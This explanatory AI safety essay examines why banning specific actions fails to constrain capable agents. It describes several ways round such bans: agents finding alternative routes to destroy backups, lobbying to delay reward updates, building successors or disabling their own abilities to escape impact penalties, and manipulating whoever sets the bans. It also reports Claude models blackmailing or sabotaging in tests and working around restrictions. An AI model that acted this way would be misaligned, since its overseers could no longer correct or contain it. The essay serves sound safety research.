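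In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found a fleet design for a naval wargame in which damaged ships traded places with undamaged warships held in reserve. The game's organizers changed the rules to slow these exchanges. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

Patching sometimes takes only a few rounds. The disk-space assistant chose the best of its five plans once two others were removed, because only those two harmful plans ranked above it. If a hundred ways of destroying the backups had ranked above it, the company would have had to find all hundred.

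Arbital therefore recommends listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not do, because a list of bans permits anything new that the agent thinks of. But a list of permissions also rules out good ideas that nobody has had yet.

In a comment on the entry, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that reasonable designers wouldn't build an agent to maximize an explicit goal minus a list of bad methods, because such a design would fail for many other reasons. Yudkowsky expected more promising designs to search for the highest-scoring option too. Today's language models have no written goal that developers could patch in this way. But developers do correct them with examples of good behaviour, which raises a similar question about what the models learn.

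### Can an agent learn the point of a patch?

Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent could learn the general purpose of its patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner patches it by forbidding it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and, after another ban, a red one. The robot could work out what the bans have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. Even obeying the ban on white vases requires some generalization, because a white vase looks different in different rooms and lighting.

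Several rules can fit the same bans. A robot banned from breaking vases of certain listed colours might learn not to break any vases, not to break vases of those colours, or not to let its owner find out about a broken vase. More examples don't help the robot distinguish between these rules if the examples fit all of them. Armstrong recognized that an agent might instead learn to manipulate the person who sets the bans.

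In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model generalizes from training examples. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of examples and measured how often it still misbehaved.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
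|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An assistant behaves well in very similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with the assistant's ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An assistant advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies of the tests, although the advice resembled the tests much less and contained about a twenty-eighth as much text. The advice also gave the best results on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate measures, so the developers would have had less warning of the remaining problem.

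These results support Armstrong's suggestion, but only when the training includes reasons. Examples of correct behaviour without reasons removed only about a third of the misbehaviour, even in situations very similar to the examples. The remaining 1 percent misbehaviour rate could also matter in heavy use. If a model faced 100 such situations, each with an independent 1 percent risk, it would have a 63 percent chance of misbehaving at least once.

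*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that examples alone don't determine which rule a model learns. Before the usual training on examples, the researchers trained models on documents that discussed a set of written principles. Two models could then learn different values from the same examples, depending on the principles in the documents.

### Few actions, many plans

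Removing an action rules out every plan that uses it, including plans nobody has thought of. But the remaining actions can still form an enormous number of plans, and an agent can often make up for the lost actions by taking more steps. With four actions, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of 20 steps. With two actions, there are only about a million, but there are again 1.1 trillion if the agent can take 40 steps.

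As an extreme example, engineers can build a computer with only one instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a given point in the program if the result is zero or less. This computer can still add 5 to 3 by subtracting 5 from 0, which gives −5, and then subtracting −5 from 3, which gives 8. With enough memory and time, it can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, but more slowly.

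Other short lists of actions do limit what an agent can achieve. If a lift's only button sends it up one floor, no number of presses will take it to the basement. To find out what a restriction prevents, a designer has to work out which outcomes the remaining actions can produce.

### Cutting every path

A restriction prevents an outcome exactly when it blocks at least one step on every path from the agent's current state to that outcome. A *path* is a sequence of actions and their possible results, however unlikely. Doing nothing counts as an action, so if the outcome might happen while the agent does nothing, no restriction on the agent can rule it out.

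In a small model, a program can check this condition by working forwards:

1. S₀ contains only the current state.
2. Sₖ₊₁ contains everything in Sₖ, plus every state that a permitted action in one of those states might lead to.
3. When the set stops growing, the restriction holds if the set doesn't contain the harmful outcome.

Engineers who compute a safe set for a shield work backwards from the outcome instead.

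Suppose a company gives its disk-space assistant ten tasks and wants to make sure that the assistant can't destroy the backups. There are three routes to that outcome, and each needs an action that the assistant also uses for ordinary work:

| Action | Route to the outcome | Tasks that need the action |
|---|---|---|
| Change storage settings | Make the backups expire at once | 2 |
| Overwrite files | Replace the backups with empty files | 3 |
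| Delete files | Delete the backups | 4 |

Nine of the ten tasks each need exactly one of these three actions, and the tenth needs none. If the company blocks changes to the storage settings, the assistant can no longer do two of the tasks. But an assistant that benefits from destroying the backups and plans perfectly will delete or overwrite them instead. If the company also blocks overwriting, it loses five tasks in total, and the assistant can still delete the backups. To protect them, the company has to block all three actions, which leaves the assistant able to do only one of the ten tasks.

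The company can lose fewer tasks by blocking a step that all three routes share. Each route ends with a change to the files on the backup disk, so the company could block all three by using a disk that accepts new files but prevents anyone from altering or erasing existing ones. If only one of the ten tasks involves removing old backups, the company loses one task instead of nine.

The disk has to block such changes no matter who or what requests them. If it blocked only the assistant's own requests, the assistant could still get files erased by changing the storage settings, because the backup software would erase the expired files. The same gap appears whenever an agent can start a program with wider permissions than its own.

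### When a better planner makes a difference

Partial restrictions can still help against an agent that doesn't plan perfectly. Suppose the assistant would benefit from destroying the backups and has a probability f of finding each open route, independently of the others. With k routes open, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The table shows this chance when the company blocks the least costly actions first.

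| Actions removed | Tasks lost | f = 10% | f = 50% | f = 90% | f = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | 88% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 19% | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the weakest planner, giving up five tasks reduces the risk from 27 to 10 percent, which the company might think worthwhile, but with a perfect planner it doesn't reduce the risk at all. A restriction that works well with one model can therefore fail when the company installs a more capable one, even if the permissions and files stay the same.

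If the company's model of the world is right, removing all three actions leaves no route to find, so a better planner makes no difference. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the engineers missed a fourth route, such as a message that persuades an employee to erase the disk. The weakest planner then has a 1 percent chance of destroying the backups and the perfect planner has a 10 percent chance, so planning ability matters again.

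Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases identified so far.

Designers can also try to remove the agent's reason to look for another route to the same outcome. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) studied an agent whose operators can update its reward function. A penalty for manipulating the operators might contain loopholes, and an agent with a lot to gain would have a strong incentive to find them.

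In one simulation, the agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, people update the reward so that the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or it can build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying, which delays the update by L steps.

The agent loses 2 points each time it lobbies. It gains 10 points for each step of delay, because it earns 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. Ignoring discounting, lobbying therefore raises its score once L exceeds about 0.2. In the simulation, the agent didn't lobby when L was 0. When L was 2 or 5, it delayed the update for the entire run.

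Holtman then gave the agent compensation equal to what it loses from the update. After six steps, 19 remain. The agent could have earned 380 points in them from petrol cars and can now earn 190 from electric ones, so the compensation is 190 points, again ignoring discounting. The agent has nothing to gain from a delay, so it never lobbied at any value of L, even when it had more influence.

The compensation doesn't cover every route. For example, the agent might take apart the terminal that people use for updates because it needs the parts, or it might build other agents that have no such terminal.

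### Abilities passed to a successor

An agent can also get around an impact penalty by building another agent. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in what the original agent itself could achieve, so it can fail to penalize abilities the agent gives to a successor. Researchers call this the *sub-agent problem*. They call a measure *indexical* if it depends on what one particular agent can do.

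In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) works through a grid world with two buttons. A robot earns its reward when any robot reaches the blue button. The auxiliary goal is to reach the red button, which stands for a dangerous ability. The robot starts eight steps from the red button and gets a penalty whenever it could reach that button in fewer steps.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's attainable utility for the red button is 0.9⁸ at the start, or about 0.43. The short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where the attainable utility would rise to 0.9. The penalty there would be 0.47λ, so the robot takes a long detour if λ is high enough.

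The robot can do better by building a second robot from nearby parts and sending it down the short corridor. The first robot stays eight steps from the red button, so it gets no penalty. This is worthwhile if building the second robot takes fewer steps than the detour adds.

To avoid the penalty, the first robot must not be able to redirect the second. If the second robot would obey a call to "go south", the first could get the red button pressed in one step, and the penalty would return. The first robot therefore has to set the second's program beforehand and give up control of it.

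A designer might try to include the successor's abilities in the penalty, but would first have to define a successor. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor could do the same job as the second robot. AUP measures what an agent could achieve if it pursued another goal, and that measure makes no sense for a boulder.

The robot may not even need a successor. If it can disable its own ability to turn while walking, it can pass the red button without ever being able to step onto it, and so avoid the impact penalty. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building a machine.

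### Which penalties miss a successor

Whether a successor can escape a penalty depends on what the penalty measures. The table uses the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.

| What the penalty measures | Example | Can a successor get around it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | AUP's penalty on gains | Yes |
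| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Relative reachability, AUP's penalty on losses | No |
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables | No |

A penalty on losses still works because the agent can't give away an ability without losing it. Suppose the first robot gives its legs to the second, which needs them. The first robot then can't reach the red button, so its attainable utility falls from 0.43 to 0 and it gets a penalty. It could avoid the penalty by keeping the second robot under its orders, but then it keeps the ability, as the penalty requires.

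Armstrong concludes that the problem undermines AUP more than relative reachability. AUP is meant to limit an agent's power, while relative reachability is meant to keep many states within reach. But as Naiff and Goel explain, relative reachability doesn't penalize an agent for becoming powerful enough to change the world drastically and still be able to reach most states.

Measuring changes in the world includes the second robot's effects as well as the first's, much as the backup disk blocks changes from any program. The designer then has to decide which changes matter, and that is hard to do without bringing in human values.

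Under the inaction baseline, the successor is still partly constrained. It can walk past the red button, but if it were going to step onto it, the first robot would get a penalty as the successor approached, because the first robot's attainable utility would rise once it could just wait for the successor to press the button. The penalty on having an ability therefore becomes a weaker penalty on using it. This still prevents the outcome that the auxiliary goal describes, but it lets the successor gain power that it could use in other ways.

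The stepwise baseline is even weaker without inaction rollouts. It compares each action with doing nothing, so once the successor exists, the first robot can do nothing forever and never get another penalty, whatever the successor does. Only building the successor could trigger a penalty, and Armstrong shows how to avoid that too. The first robot programs the successor to stand still for two turns, so activating it doesn't immediately change the first robot's ability to reach the red button. With inaction rollouts, which the most successful version of AUP used in the small grids, the successor is under roughly the same limits as with the inaction baseline.

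Armstrong designed these successors by hand for a world with one auxiliary goal, so the examples prove that the gap exists but not that a trained agent would find it. With thirty auxiliary goals, the successor would have to keep the first agent's ability to achieve each one almost unchanged. That is much harder to arrange, though a capable agent also has more ways to do it. The successor doesn't have to eliminate the penalty, because the agent benefits as long as the penalty is lower than it would be if the agent did the work itself.

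Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task, so that the agent gets a penalty for becoming better able to do that task. To keep this measured ability low, a successor would have to limit how well the first agent could do its task. Armstrong replied that the agent could time the construction so that it would be equally able to do the task whether it finished the successor now or waited a turn, leaving no gain to penalize. Turner agreed that the underlying problem remained, since an agent can still restrict its own future actions to lower its penalty. The change also weakens AUP's protection against side effects, because breaking a vase that has nothing to do with the agent's task no longer brings a penalty.

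*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds the agent's objective from five components: a low-impact term based on AUP, deference to people, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness and a limited task reward. The components have a strict order of priority, so no amount of task reward can outweigh the safety components. Nayebi proves a guarantee that covers agents that create other agents and allows for some error in how well the agent has learned each component. In this design, the low-impact term doesn't have to control successors on its own.
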